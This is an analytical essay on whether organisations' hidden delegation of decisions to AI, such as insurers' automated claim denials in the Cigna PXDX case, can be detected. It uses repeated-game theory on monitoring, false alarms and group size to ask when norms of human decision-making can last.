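# Can anyone tell when a decision has been handed to AI? Detection as a condition for norms of human decision-making

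## What would a norm against AI delegation forbid, and who would have to see a breach?

AI delegation means letting an AI system's output settle a consequential decision, with little or no independent human judgement. Many laws, professional codes and company policies reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether an insurer pays for a treatment or whether a journal accepts a paper. These are restraint norms, which are shared rules against doing something that would benefit each party that did it. Delegating saves time and money, and it often leaves no mark on the finished decision. Whether such a norm can last therefore depends partly on observability, which is how reliably and how soon other people can notice a breach and identify who committed it.

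Delegation differs from ordinary use of software in what the human does with the output. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with limited checking, limited comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. Under this definition, asking a chatbot for background need not count as delegation, but acting on its answer may. They concede that nobody yet knows how common delegation in this strong sense is, because most studies measure willingness or self-reported use.

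Health insurance will be our running example. American insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states one of the insurer's doctors must review the claim first. Suppose an insurer buys software that reads each claim and recommends whether to pay it. A doctor who checks each recommendation against the patient's file before deciding is using decision support, even if she agrees with the software 19 times in 20. If another doctor signs fifty recommendations without reading the files, she has delegated the decisions, even though her name is on every letter. Both doctors might send the same letters, so we can't tell from the outcomes or the rate of agreement which of them delegated.

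Something close to this happened at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's PXDX system compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures the company accepted for it. Mismatches went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called this description incorrect and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. PXDX was a matching rule, not AI in the modern sense, but the case is useful because of the doctors' role.

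California has since made the norm law in Senate Bill 1120 (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). No AI, algorithm or other software tool may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, and they must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The ban on software decisions does not list approvals, so it mainly affects refusals of care.

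The same norm exists in softer forms. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF. Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. This helped persuade a federal judge to let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's PXDX algorithm go forward, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

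"Review and consider" is the difficult part. Organisational economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the distinction to workplaces that use AI. A doctor who signs denials unread has formal authority but not real authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval has substance only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise, approval risks becoming ceremonial. These conditions are attractive because an auditor could check most of them. But they only describe what the doctor is able to do, and a doctor with the whole file on screen and every right to overrule may still approve the recommendation without considering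 it.

Any definition of delegation will leave some cases unclear. Whoever selects the evidence can shape a decision without the power to approve it, so a doctor who thinks hard about a summary the software wrote is somewhere between using the software for support and delegating to it.

### What outsiders can see, and when

Someone who suspects delegation at an insurer might want to know three facts:

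1. that a system exists;
2. what part it plays in the decision, from sorting the queue to fixing the answer;
3. whether the human who signed exercised judgement.

The presence of AI software is the easiest to see, because it leaves contracts and invoices. Its role in a decision is harder to see, but it shows in manuals and workflow settings. Human judgement is the hardest to see, because it happens in somebody's head and leaves only indirect traces, such as the time spent on a file.

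Insurers' use of AI is close to common knowledge. KFF cites a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in which 84% of 93 responding insurers used AI or machine learning for a broad range of tasks, including deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment. An outsider who assumed that a given insurer had such tools would usually be right, but would know no more about any particular denial.

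The patient learns of the denial almost at once, but learns little else. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, told ProPublica that he had known nothing of PXDX before the bill came. The vague wording of the letter made him suspicious. He appealed and lost, then went to an independent reviewer. Seven months after he had taken the test, the reviewer found it justified. That finding established that the denial was wrong, but not how Cigna had reached it. Few patients get that far. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial.

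Colleagues know the most about a breach and are the first to know. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared, and one doctor's total for January and February 2022 was 121,000 denials. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 days of eight hours each, she would have had less than ten seconds per denial. Anyone who saw that spreadsheet could infer the third fact without asking her. But the people who saw it worked for Cigna, and two former Cigna doctors who talked to the reporters withheld their names because they feared breaching confidentiality agreements.

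A rival insurer can learn fairly early, through the people it hires, that a system exists and roughly what it does. Alan Muney, who developed PXDX, said that his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives said such systems exist in various forms across the industry. But the rival cannot see whether the other firm's doctors read the files.

Regulators may have the power to inspect an insurer's system without having used it. Cigna had used its system for more than a decade when Maryland's insurance officials commented on it, and they were responding to a reporter's description. California's statute allows inspection of insurers' tools, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit them at any time. But such state rules probably do not apply to self-funded employer plans, which KFF reports cover most workers with insurance through their jobs. Monahan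 (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, a review of work by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, adds that trade-secret claims shield coverage algorithms from scrutiny.

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, but the process is slow. In some cases insurers have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that proving otherwise can be difficult. Patients sued Cigna over PXDX in 2023. By August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, lawyers were still questioning its witnesses, and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

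Lawmakers have begun to address all three facts. A 2026 bill in the House of Representatives, which Skeete summarises in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, would make insurers disclose in denial notices that they used AI, what role it played and what credentials the reviewer holds. The credentials are a proxy, an observable stand-in for what nobody can see. They are a weak one here, because Van Terheyden's letter already carried a qualified doctor's signature, which is what made the denial look like a medical judgement.

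### The temptation to break ranks

Why would an insurer that had promised to keep doctors in charge break the promise? The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Take two insurers that have both made the pledge. Each can keep it (cooperate) or quietly let the software decide (defect). In the notation of Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, one insurer's payoffs in a single period are:

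| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **It defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

Both g and ℓ are positive. The gain from defecting, g, is the extra profit from cutting out the doctors while the other firm still pays for them. The loss, ℓ, falls on an insurer that keeps its promise alone. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each firm and mutual defection 0, which assumes that the pledge benefits both firms, perhaps by earning patients' trust or avoiding a harsher law. Defecting yields 1 + g instead of 1 if the other firm cooperates, and 0 instead of −ℓ if it defects. Defection is better either way, so both firms defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

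Cigna's records give a rough idea of g. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or some $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary reviewed denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, reviewing each claim before denying it would have cost more than paying it, so Cigna stood to gain only by skipping the review.

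For ℓ, there are arguments but no measurements. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI, and possibly to become uncompetitive. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI users in general. Each user delegates in a way that suits their own circumstances, and together they degrade standards of knowledge they all rely on.

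Repetition can change the result. Insurers meet in the same market year after year, and a firm that defects today may pay for it later. How much "later" counts depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth of a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now. Suppose each insurer cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. The threat is credible, since against a firm that will always defect, 0 is better than −ℓ. An insurer that keeps cooperating earns 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ). One that defects earns 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

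1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The minimum discount factor is 0.2 when g = 0.25, 0.5 when g = 1, and 0.9 when g = 9. Meeting the condition makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two firms that each expect the other to defect will both defect.

The formula also assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that each insurer sees exactly what the other did in time to respond in the next period. A practice that stays hidden for ten years falls far short of this assumption. Cooperation is harder to sustain when signals are noisy or when each firm sees signals that the other does not.

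Seeing a breach helps only if somebody can respond to it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI and thereby reduce the consumer spending they all depend on. The model concerns jobs, not decisions, but its structure is similar. Every firm sees the damage perfectly, but each chooses only once, so none can respond when another defects. Once there are enough firms, they automate more than is best for them jointly.

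This suggests a testable claim that restraint lasts when breaches are visible, actors are few and gains are small. The conditions on visibility and gains follow directly from the formula. The model has only two actors, so the condition on their number rests on an older argument, which Hila traces to the economist Mancur Olson, that the incentive to free-ride grows with group size.

### Where the dilemma fits badly

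Some actors lose by delegating. If the software errs often enough, g is negative and nobody has a reason to defect, so the norm is unnecessary. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, is testing AI for the advance approval of certain services in six states. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous". The example is imperfect because the errors and delays hurt patients and doctors first, and the agency that delegated may still benefit.

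Other delegation improves decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can improve low-quality decisions and bring expertise to people who could not otherwise afford it. Where that holds, the payoff of 0 for mutual defection is wrong, and a norm that survived would preserve the worse outcome, unless people value human decisions for another reason, such as having someone to hold responsible.

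The insurer itself is an awkward case for the model, and the table has no row for the patient. If similar systems really were widespread, insurers may have been content for all of them to delegate, and then no rival had a reason to punish another, even if it could see the delegation. Muney thought PXDX had saved billions of dollars and that everyone gains when insurers refuse to cover unneeded care. Enforcement then falls to regulators and courts, and an insurer has to weigh its savings against the chance that one of them finds out and the penalty that would follow.

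## Why does restraint fail when breaches go unseen?

An insurer that secretly lets software refuse claims saves money from the first day, while the penalty comes later or never. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two insurers, mutual restraint is still worth 1 per period to each, but each now notices a breach by the other only with probability q per period, the detection probability. An insurer that notices a breach stops cooperating for good.

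Delegating for one period brings a gain of g. With probability q it also costs the insurer all future cooperation, which is worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ) today. The pledge holds only if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ δq/(1 − δ).

The condition is the same for an insurer that plans to delegate until somebody notices, because the insurer faces the same gamble every period. When q = 1, the condition reduces to the one for perfect monitoring.

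A discount factor δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate R of about 11% per period, using the relation δ = 1/(1 + R) from *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003). All future cooperation is then worth 9, and the condition becomes g ≤ 9q. Deterring a breach with a gain of 0.5 requires a detection probability of only about 0.06, while a gain of 3 requires one third. If the gain exceeds 9, no detection rate is enough, because the breach gains more than all future cooperation is worth.

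Such low detection rates are enough only because the penalty is so severe. If a regulator instead fines the offender F in the next period and the pledge then continues, the condition becomes g ≤ δqF. With a fine of 2, twice what an insurer earns from a period of mutual restraint, the detection probability must be about 0.28, five times as high as before, to deter a gain of 0.5.

Detection can also be certain but slow. If a breach comes to light L periods later than it would under perfect monitoring, the defector collects 1 + g in each of L + 1 periods before cooperation ends. Comparing that with 1 per period forever gives

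g ≤ δ^(L+1)/(1 − δ^(L+1)).

At δ = 0.9, a five-period delay in detection cuts the largest gain from a breach that can be deterred from 9 to about 1.1, and a ten-period delay cuts it to 0.46. PXDX ran for about a decade before reporters described it. If a period is a year, even certain exposure after that long would deter only insurers with little to gain.

### False alarms

Evidence of delegation is rarely clear. A rival insurer whose denials suddenly rise may have stopped reading files, or it may have received a wave of claims for a test that its doctors distrust. A false alarm, in which someone who kept the norm is suspected of breaking it, does great harm when punishment is permanent.

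Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a period when both insurers cooperate, and let v be the average payoff per period from cooperating, with later periods discounted. Cooperation pays 1 now and survives into the next period with probability 1 − f, so

v = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − f)v, which gives v = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of f = 0.1 per period, the value of cooperating falls from 1 to about 0.53, even though nobody has broken the pledge. The first false alarm ends the pledge, and it arrives on average in the tenth period.

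False alarms also weaken deterrence. The future that a defector puts at risk is worth less, and an honest insurer may lose it anyway. If q is now the chance of an alarm in a period when one insurer defects, the condition becomes

g ≤ δ(q − f)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

Even if every breach raises an alarm, the largest tolerable gain drops from 9 to about 4.3. When q is one third, it drops from 3 to 1.1. Deterrence depends on the difference between q and f, so a monitor that accuses people equally often whether or not they breach deters no better than one that never accuses anyone.

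### What cartels taught economists about hidden cheating

Economists first worked through these problems for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. A pledge to keep doctors in charge is like a cartel in that a member can profit by secretly breaking the agreement, although the pledge should protect patients, whereas a cartel harms its customers.

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) gives the classic analysis. Any member of a cartel can gain by secretly offering customers a lower price, and Stigler argued that enforcement consists basically of detecting such offers. Once the other firms know about a price cut, they match it, and the cut is no longer profitable. A cartel that detects cheating slowly or incompletely has to set prices only a little above the competitive level or cover only the sales it can police. In the notation used here, it reduces g to suit a low q. A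 pledge on human review could be limited in the same way, for example to the most expensive treatments.

Stigler also calculated how the risk of exposure grows with the number of secret price cuts. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each cut, its chance of hearing about at least one of n cuts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 cuts and 99.996% for 1,000. He concluded that firms would cheat mainly on sales to a few large buyers.

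This arithmetic depends on customers knowing that they got a discount. A patient who gets a denial letter cannot tell whether a doctor read the file, so even hundreds of thousands of letters do not make an insurer that delegates its denials easier to catch. The doctors and programmers who take part do know, as Stigler's customers did, but there are far fewer of them.

Price-cutters hide what they do. Stigler expected them to protest their innocence or blame a disobedient subordinate, and to disguise the discount as some other favour. Rivals therefore have to infer cheating from customers switching sellers, which also happens for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), a commentary published with a reprint of his article, compares this to gambling with a die that may be loaded. Losing 20 rounds of 50, when chance would predict 15, could be bad luck, but after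 losing 400 of 1,000 you would conclude that the die is unfair. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but it gives the cheat more time to profit.

Firms can detect price-cutting sooner if they pool their evidence. In one of Stigler's examples, ten firms share 100 customers, each of whom has a 90% chance of staying with its supplier. A price-cutter could raise its sales by about 50%, taking a little from each rival, before any of them had grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals combined their figures, they would become suspicious once its sales had risen by 28.9%. But, as Stigler saw, one of the firms supplying figures may itself be cheating.

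### Why the innocent pay too

Stigler left open what firms should do when the evidence suggests cheating but might be a coincidence. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that punish anyway. Each firm chooses its own output and can't see the others', but all of them see the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume collusion.

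In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every price war follows a spell of weak demand, and every firm knows this. They still start price wars, because if the cartel ignored low prices, its members would have a reason to overproduce. A firm that tried to sit out a price war would lose money, since all the others would be competing.

In an example from Green and Porter, the weekly price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The industry would have about one price war a year and spend roughly a fifth of its time in them. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. The price wars hold the cartel together, so an observer would be wrong to take each one for its collapse. Insurers could in principle run a similar scheme, suspending their pledge for a year whenever denials across the industry passed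 some threshold. Patients would then lose human review for a year even if every doctor had been reading the files.

Firms lose less under temporary punishment than under permanent punishment, but some loss remains however patient they are. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lecture notes *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) calculates the best result two partners can achieve when they see one shared signal and always act alike. To achieve it, they ignore some alarms at random and punish just often enough to deter cheating. In the insurers' notation, the best average payoff is 1 − gf/(q − f). With g = 0.5, f = 0.1 and q = 0.5, that is about 0.88, compared with 0.53 when every alarm triggers permanent punishment. At δ = 0.9, the insurers would act on only about one alarm in six. The discount factor does not appear in the formula because more patient partners can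 punish less often but lose more each time they do, and the two effects cancel.

Much of this waste comes from not knowing whom to blame. If a single signal covers both partners, a bad one counts equally against each, so the only available punishment hurts them both. Wolitzky shows that separate signals about each partner allow a much less wasteful penalty, in which the partner whose signal is bad pays the other a fine of at least g/(q − f), or 1.25 with the same numbers. At that minimum, cheating raises the chance of paying from 10% to 50%, which adds 0.5 in expected fines and cancels the gain. Honest partners still pay fines by mistake, but they receive them equally often, so nothing is lost on average. The scheme needs partners patient enough to pay instead of walking away. Identifying which insurer committed a breach is therefore very useful even if it does nothing to make breaches easier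 to notice.

Cooperation also depends on whether partners monitor each other through bad news or good news. Wolitzky recounts a 1991 result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce about partners who react to news very quickly and share every punishment. Their cooperation can survive if the rare event is bad news that cheating makes more likely, such as a leak. If it is good news that honest work makes more likely, cooperation fails however patient the partners are. Good news is unlikely to arrive over a short period even when both are honest, so they learn almost nothing from its absence, and punishing each absence would destroy the partnership. By this reasoning, an occasional certificate that an insurer's doctors had read the files would be a poor substitute for an occasional leak showing that they had not.

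### When each side sees different evidence

In Green and Porter's model, all the firms watch the same price, an arrangement game theorists call public monitoring. Stigler's firms each see only their own sales, which is private monitoring. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) points out that a firm with low sales may then suspect a price cut while the others see nothing unusual. Insurers are closer to private monitoring, since one hears something from a doctor it has just hired and the other does not know what that doctor said. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) traces the difficulty of such games to the players' lack of shared information.

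*Topics in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), makes the problem precise with a two-period example. In the first period, two players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. In the second period, each chooses "good" or "bad". Each gets 3 if both choose good, 1 if both choose bad, and nothing if their choices differ. The second period represents the rest of the relationship, which can go well or badly but requires the players to coordinate.

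Under perfect monitoring, a simple plan works. Both players cooperate, and afterwards they choose good only if both cooperated. Cooperating yields 2 + 3 = 5, and defecting yields 3 + 1 = 4.

Now suppose each player sees a private signal instead. After mutual cooperation, each signal is good with probability 99%, and errors in the two signals are independent. If the first player cooperates and then sees a bad signal, that signal must be an error, because under the plan the second player has certainly cooperated. The second player has almost certainly seen a good signal and is about to choose good. For the first player, choosing good is worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 on average, while choosing bad is worth 0.01, so the first player ignores the bad signal. The second player can work this out beforehand, so it expects no punishment and defects to earn 3 instead of 2.

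Making the signals more accurate does not help unless they become perfect. Wolitzky proves that with imperfect, independent signals, both players defect in the first period of every equilibrium in which each strictly prefers its own choice. Even 99.9% accuracy is too low for cooperation in such an equilibrium. Under the plan, defection has zero probability, so a player attributes any bad signal to noise, however rare noise is. Green and Porter's firms also know that nobody has cheated, but they can punish because each knows that the others have seen the same low price and are about to start a price war.

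The result depends on total confidence in the other player. A real insurer would presumably give some weight to a rumour about its rival, because it was never certain of the rival. Theorists have found several ways to restore cooperation, one of which includes this kind of doubt.

**Correlated signals.** If the two players' signals usually agree, a player who sees a bad one can infer that the other has probably seen one too and is about to choose bad. Choosing bad is then the best reply, so the threat works again. Wolitzky calls this case important but very special. Unlike gossip from new employees, a newspaper investigation comes close to it, since every insurer can read the story on the same morning.

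Players can also tell each other what they have seen, so that private evidence becomes shared. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how makers of lysine, an animal feed additive, did this in the early 1990s. Each company reported its monthly sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, a cartel member, and any company over its quota had to buy from those under theirs. The paper shows that honest reporting can be in each firm's interest if total demand is not too volatile. The lysine agreement was largely successful, but some members still lied, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Insurers reporting how many files their doctors had really read could lie more easily, because a careful reading may leave no trace, whereas a sale involves a customer and a shipment.

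Mixed strategies, in which a player sometimes defects at random, give the other player a reason to take bad signals seriously, since a bad signal might reflect a real breach. The drawback is that they require some defection. In a related approach, each player responds to signals with just enough punishment to leave the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither needs to guess what the other has seen. Wolitzky reports that theorists have used this approach to prove that cooperation is possible under very general kinds of private monitoring.

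But indifference is fragile, because the required chance of punishing a bad signal depends on the players' patience, δ. When signals are nearly perfect, that chance is about g(1 − δ)/δ, which for g = 0.5 is 5.6% at δ = 0.9 and 2.6% at δ = 0.95. Players who misjudge each other's patience will get it wrong. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines strategies that stay optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. With independent private signals, the only outcome such strategies support in the prisoner's dilemma is constant defection. Under perfect monitoring, the players need only know that δ is above some threshold, which is much easier to be sure of than its exact value. Wolitzky also argues that an indifferent player has no particular reason to base the choice on an uninformative signal, and that any slight preference for one action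 could determine it instead.

This makes it hard to believe that insurers would keep a pledge by using mixed strategies. Shared evidence, either from a public event or from reports that somebody can check, looks more promising. These results apply to players who calculate perfectly, so we need laboratory experiments to learn how people treat unreliable signals.

### How much information restraint needs

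The examples so far each assume a particular punishment or a particular way of distributing the evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit that applies to every equilibrium, whether monitoring is public or private, as long as it is imperfect:

deviation gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

In symbols, g ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) · χ² · V). If the inequality fails, the players cannot sustain that pattern of behaviour by any strategy.

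The deviation gain is the average of g over the whole course of play. Averaging matters because a clever scheme can create a strong incentive at one moment only by weakening incentives at others.

Patience enters through δ/(1 − δ), which rises from 9 at δ = 0.9 to 99 at δ = 0.99.

Detectability, written χ², measures how much a breach changes the probabilities of the signals. Let p(y) be the probability of signal y when a player keeps the norm and p′(y) its probability when the player breaks it. Then χ² is the sum, over all signals, of p(y) × [(p(y) − p′(y))/p(y)]². For an alarm that sounds with probability f when the norm is kept and q when it is broken, this equals (q − f)²/(f(1 − f)). An alarm whose probability rises from 10% to 20% has a detectability of 0.11, while one that rises from 1% to 11% has one of 1.01. The second is about nine times as informative, even though both rise by ten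 percentage points, because it seldom sounds when the norm is kept.

Payoff variance is how much a player's payoff changes from period to period while everybody follows the equilibrium. A signal can motivate someone only if it raises or lowers what they earn. When signals are noisy, some of these rewards and penalties have to occur even when nobody cheats, as when Green and Porter's firms lose profits in price wars.

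The square root arises because the same future payoffs have to deter cheating in every period. A player with δ = 0.99 cares about roughly the next 100 periods. Suppose the players collect signals for 100 periods and then decide whether to punish. Chance alone shifts the number of bad signals by about ten, the square root of 100, so a single breach has only about a one-in-ten chance of changing the verdict. The future therefore provides nearer 10 periods' worth of motivation than 100. Greater patience still helps, but much less than the simple formulas suggest.

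Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 in which a separate signal reports each player's action correctly with probability π. At δ = 0.9, the bound allows mutual cooperation in at most 99% of periods when π = 0.9, and in at most 73% when π = 0.6. When π = 0.55, slightly better than a coin toss, it allows none. These percentages give later periods less weight, and actual players might cooperate less than the bound allows.

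The bound still applies if a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately advises each player what to do. Pooling evidence, talking to each other or appointing a common auditor can therefore help players use their signals better, but cannot get them past the limit set by those signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. When signals are public and each player has a separate one, nearly every outcome that improves on mutual defection becomes possible once detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, provided no signal is too rare. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses the further difficulties that arise in large groups.

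A rival insurer cannot detect some AI delegation at all. If careful and careless doctors would send the same letters at the same rate, detectability is zero, and so is the right-hand side of the bound, whatever the discount factor. Rivals and regulators could not change this by pooling their letters. They would need a different kind of signal, such as the monthly counts on Cigna's internal scorecards.

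## How do the number of actors and the size of the gain change the answer?

Scorecards might expose two insurers, but many norms have to bind far more parties. Suppose five AI companies promise that people will decide when a new model is safe to release, and fifty thousand employers promise that people will decide whom to hire. A small office could follow the five companies closely, but nobody could read the hiring files of all fifty thousand employers. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky work out how much more information the larger group needs.

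### One alarm for everyone

Suppose at first that nobody makes mistakes. At the end of each period, a public alarm rings if anyone has broken the promise, and everyone then stops cooperating. The alarm doesn't identify who broke the promise, but it works as well for fifty thousand employers as for five companies, because each party knows that its own breach would set off the alarm even if everyone else kept the promise. The patience needed to sustain cooperation therefore doesn't depend on the size of the group.

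Suppose each party also breaks the rule by accident in 1% of periods, independently of the others, as when a tired recruiter approves a ranking she meant to check. With five companies, the alarm stays silent in 95% of periods if nobody breaks the rule deliberately, so a deliberate breach still makes a difference. With fifty thousand employers, about 500 break the rule by accident every period, so the alarm always rings and no employer gains by complying. Setting the alarm to ring only at 500 breaches helps a little, but one more breach then matters only if exactly 499 other employers slip, which happens in about 1.8% of periods.

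The general result uses channel capacity, C, a measure from information theory of the most that one period's signals can reveal about what everybody did. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is large, where N is the number of players. If slips are independent, the information that the signals hold about each party adds up to at most C, so the average per party is at most C/N. The signals do little to deter a party whose conduct hardly affects them. To keep C/N constant as the group grows, C must grow in proportion to N.

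An industry-wide total can't meet this requirement, because it provides about as much information when there are five firms as when there are fifty thousand. Online marketplaces meet it by keeping a separate rating for each seller. The number of actors also matters less when few of them face the temptation. In one of the paper's examples, a single seller can cut quality and any number of buyers can only buy or walk away, so watching the seller is enough. By the same logic, serving millions of patients does not make the insurers' pledge harder to police.

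A regulator cannot tell from these results how many parties are too many, because the bound behind the theorem contains a constant that becomes very large when slips are rare. With δ = 0.9, slips in 1% of periods, a gain of 1 and payoffs that span 3 units, the bound rules out full cooperation under a one-bit alarm only when the group exceeds about 1.1 million. The alarm described above is nearly useless in much smaller groups. The theorem does allow a rough comparison between groups, in which fifty thousand employers need roughly ten thousand times as much information as five companies. Even this comparison assumes that slips are independent. If every employer slipped at once, say because all had bought the same faulty software, the bound would no longer tighten as the group grew.

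### Inspecting a share

Random auditing is a simple way to supply the information. In each period an inspector checks each party with probability C/N, which comes to C parties on average, and publishes what they did. Suppose an offender whom the inspector catches loses all future benefits of cooperation. The detection probability q is then C/N, and the earlier condition linking g and q gives these results at δ = 0.9, leaving accidental slips aside:

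| Parties | Inspections per period | Share inspected | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.018 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.002% | 0.00018 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 1.8 |

One inspection per period deters five companies because it covers a fifth of them, but it has practically no effect on fifty thousand employers. Deterring those employers as much would take ten thousand inspections per period, which would cover the same share.

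No other scheme could do much better than random audits. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits sustain cooperation when (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is small. This is nearly the reverse of the condition under which cooperation is impossible, because the two differ only by the factor log(N), which is about 11 for a group of fifty thousand. But these results assume a fixed range of payoffs. A regulator that could raise its fines tenfold could deter the same gain with a tenth of the inspections.

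### Why group punishment fails

Audits make it possible to punish only the offender, whereas the price wars in Green and Porter's model punish every firm. Punishing everyone works only in small groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky open with David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the whole project collapses if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people could not.

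The five companies' situation is close to that of Hume's neighbours. With 1% slips, a group penalty would be applied by mistake in about 5% of periods, and at δ = 0.9 it could still deter a gain of up to 5.9. No penalty threshold works for the employers. A threshold of 500 breaches would trigger the penalty in about half of all periods even when nobody cheats, so cooperation would soon end and the threat of losing it would deter no one. A threshold of 600 would almost eliminate false alarms, but the chance that one employer's breach brings the total to the threshold would fall to about one in 700,000. To deter a gain of 1, future cooperation would then have to be worth about 700,000 periods of mutual restraint, but at δ = 0.9 it is worth only 9.

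In general, the patience that group punishment requires grows almost exponentially with the number of actors. This holds even when everyone can see exactly what everyone else did, so better evidence does not help. Large groups that do cooperate tend to punish offenders individually. For example, Quebec's maple syrup federation, which has more than 7,000 producers, can impound a rule-breaker's syrup and ultimately take the farm.

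*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that when some members of a large group never contribute to a common good, rewarding contributors isn't enough to sustain voluntary provision, but penalising those who hold back can be. On this reasoning, a paid certificate for employers who keep humans in charge would do less than a fine for those who don't.

### When strangers can discipline each other

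Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) seems to contradict all this. It showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when members know only what has happened to them. In its model, members play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs and cannot recognise each other. Everybody starts by cooperating, and anybody who meets a defector defects from then on. Defection therefore spreads from a single breach until it reaches the person who started it.

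The number of defectors roughly doubles each period at first, and sixteen doublings are enough to pass fifty thousand. As Wolitzky explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), the threat of spreading defection works when (1 − δ) log(N) is small, a much weaker condition than requiring (1 − δ)N to be small.

Kandori's model, however, assumes that players never make mistakes. Among employers who made 500 mistakes a period, the infection would never die out. Later theorists designed versions that survive occasional errors, but only if errors are rare across the whole group, which is hard to achieve in a large group.

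People who always defect do even more damage. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that if each member has some small chance of being such a person, cooperation among anonymous strangers collapses in large populations, however patient the rest are. A group with 501 constant defectors looks almost the same as one with 500, so a rational member can defect too without noticeably changing how others behave.

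Contagion thus suits small or nearly error-free groups whose members see directly how their partners treat them. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* adds that community enforcement is efficient for low-stakes relationships. Employers fit all of these conditions poorly. They do not deal with each other in pairs, and none of them sees how another made a hire, so contagion could not start.

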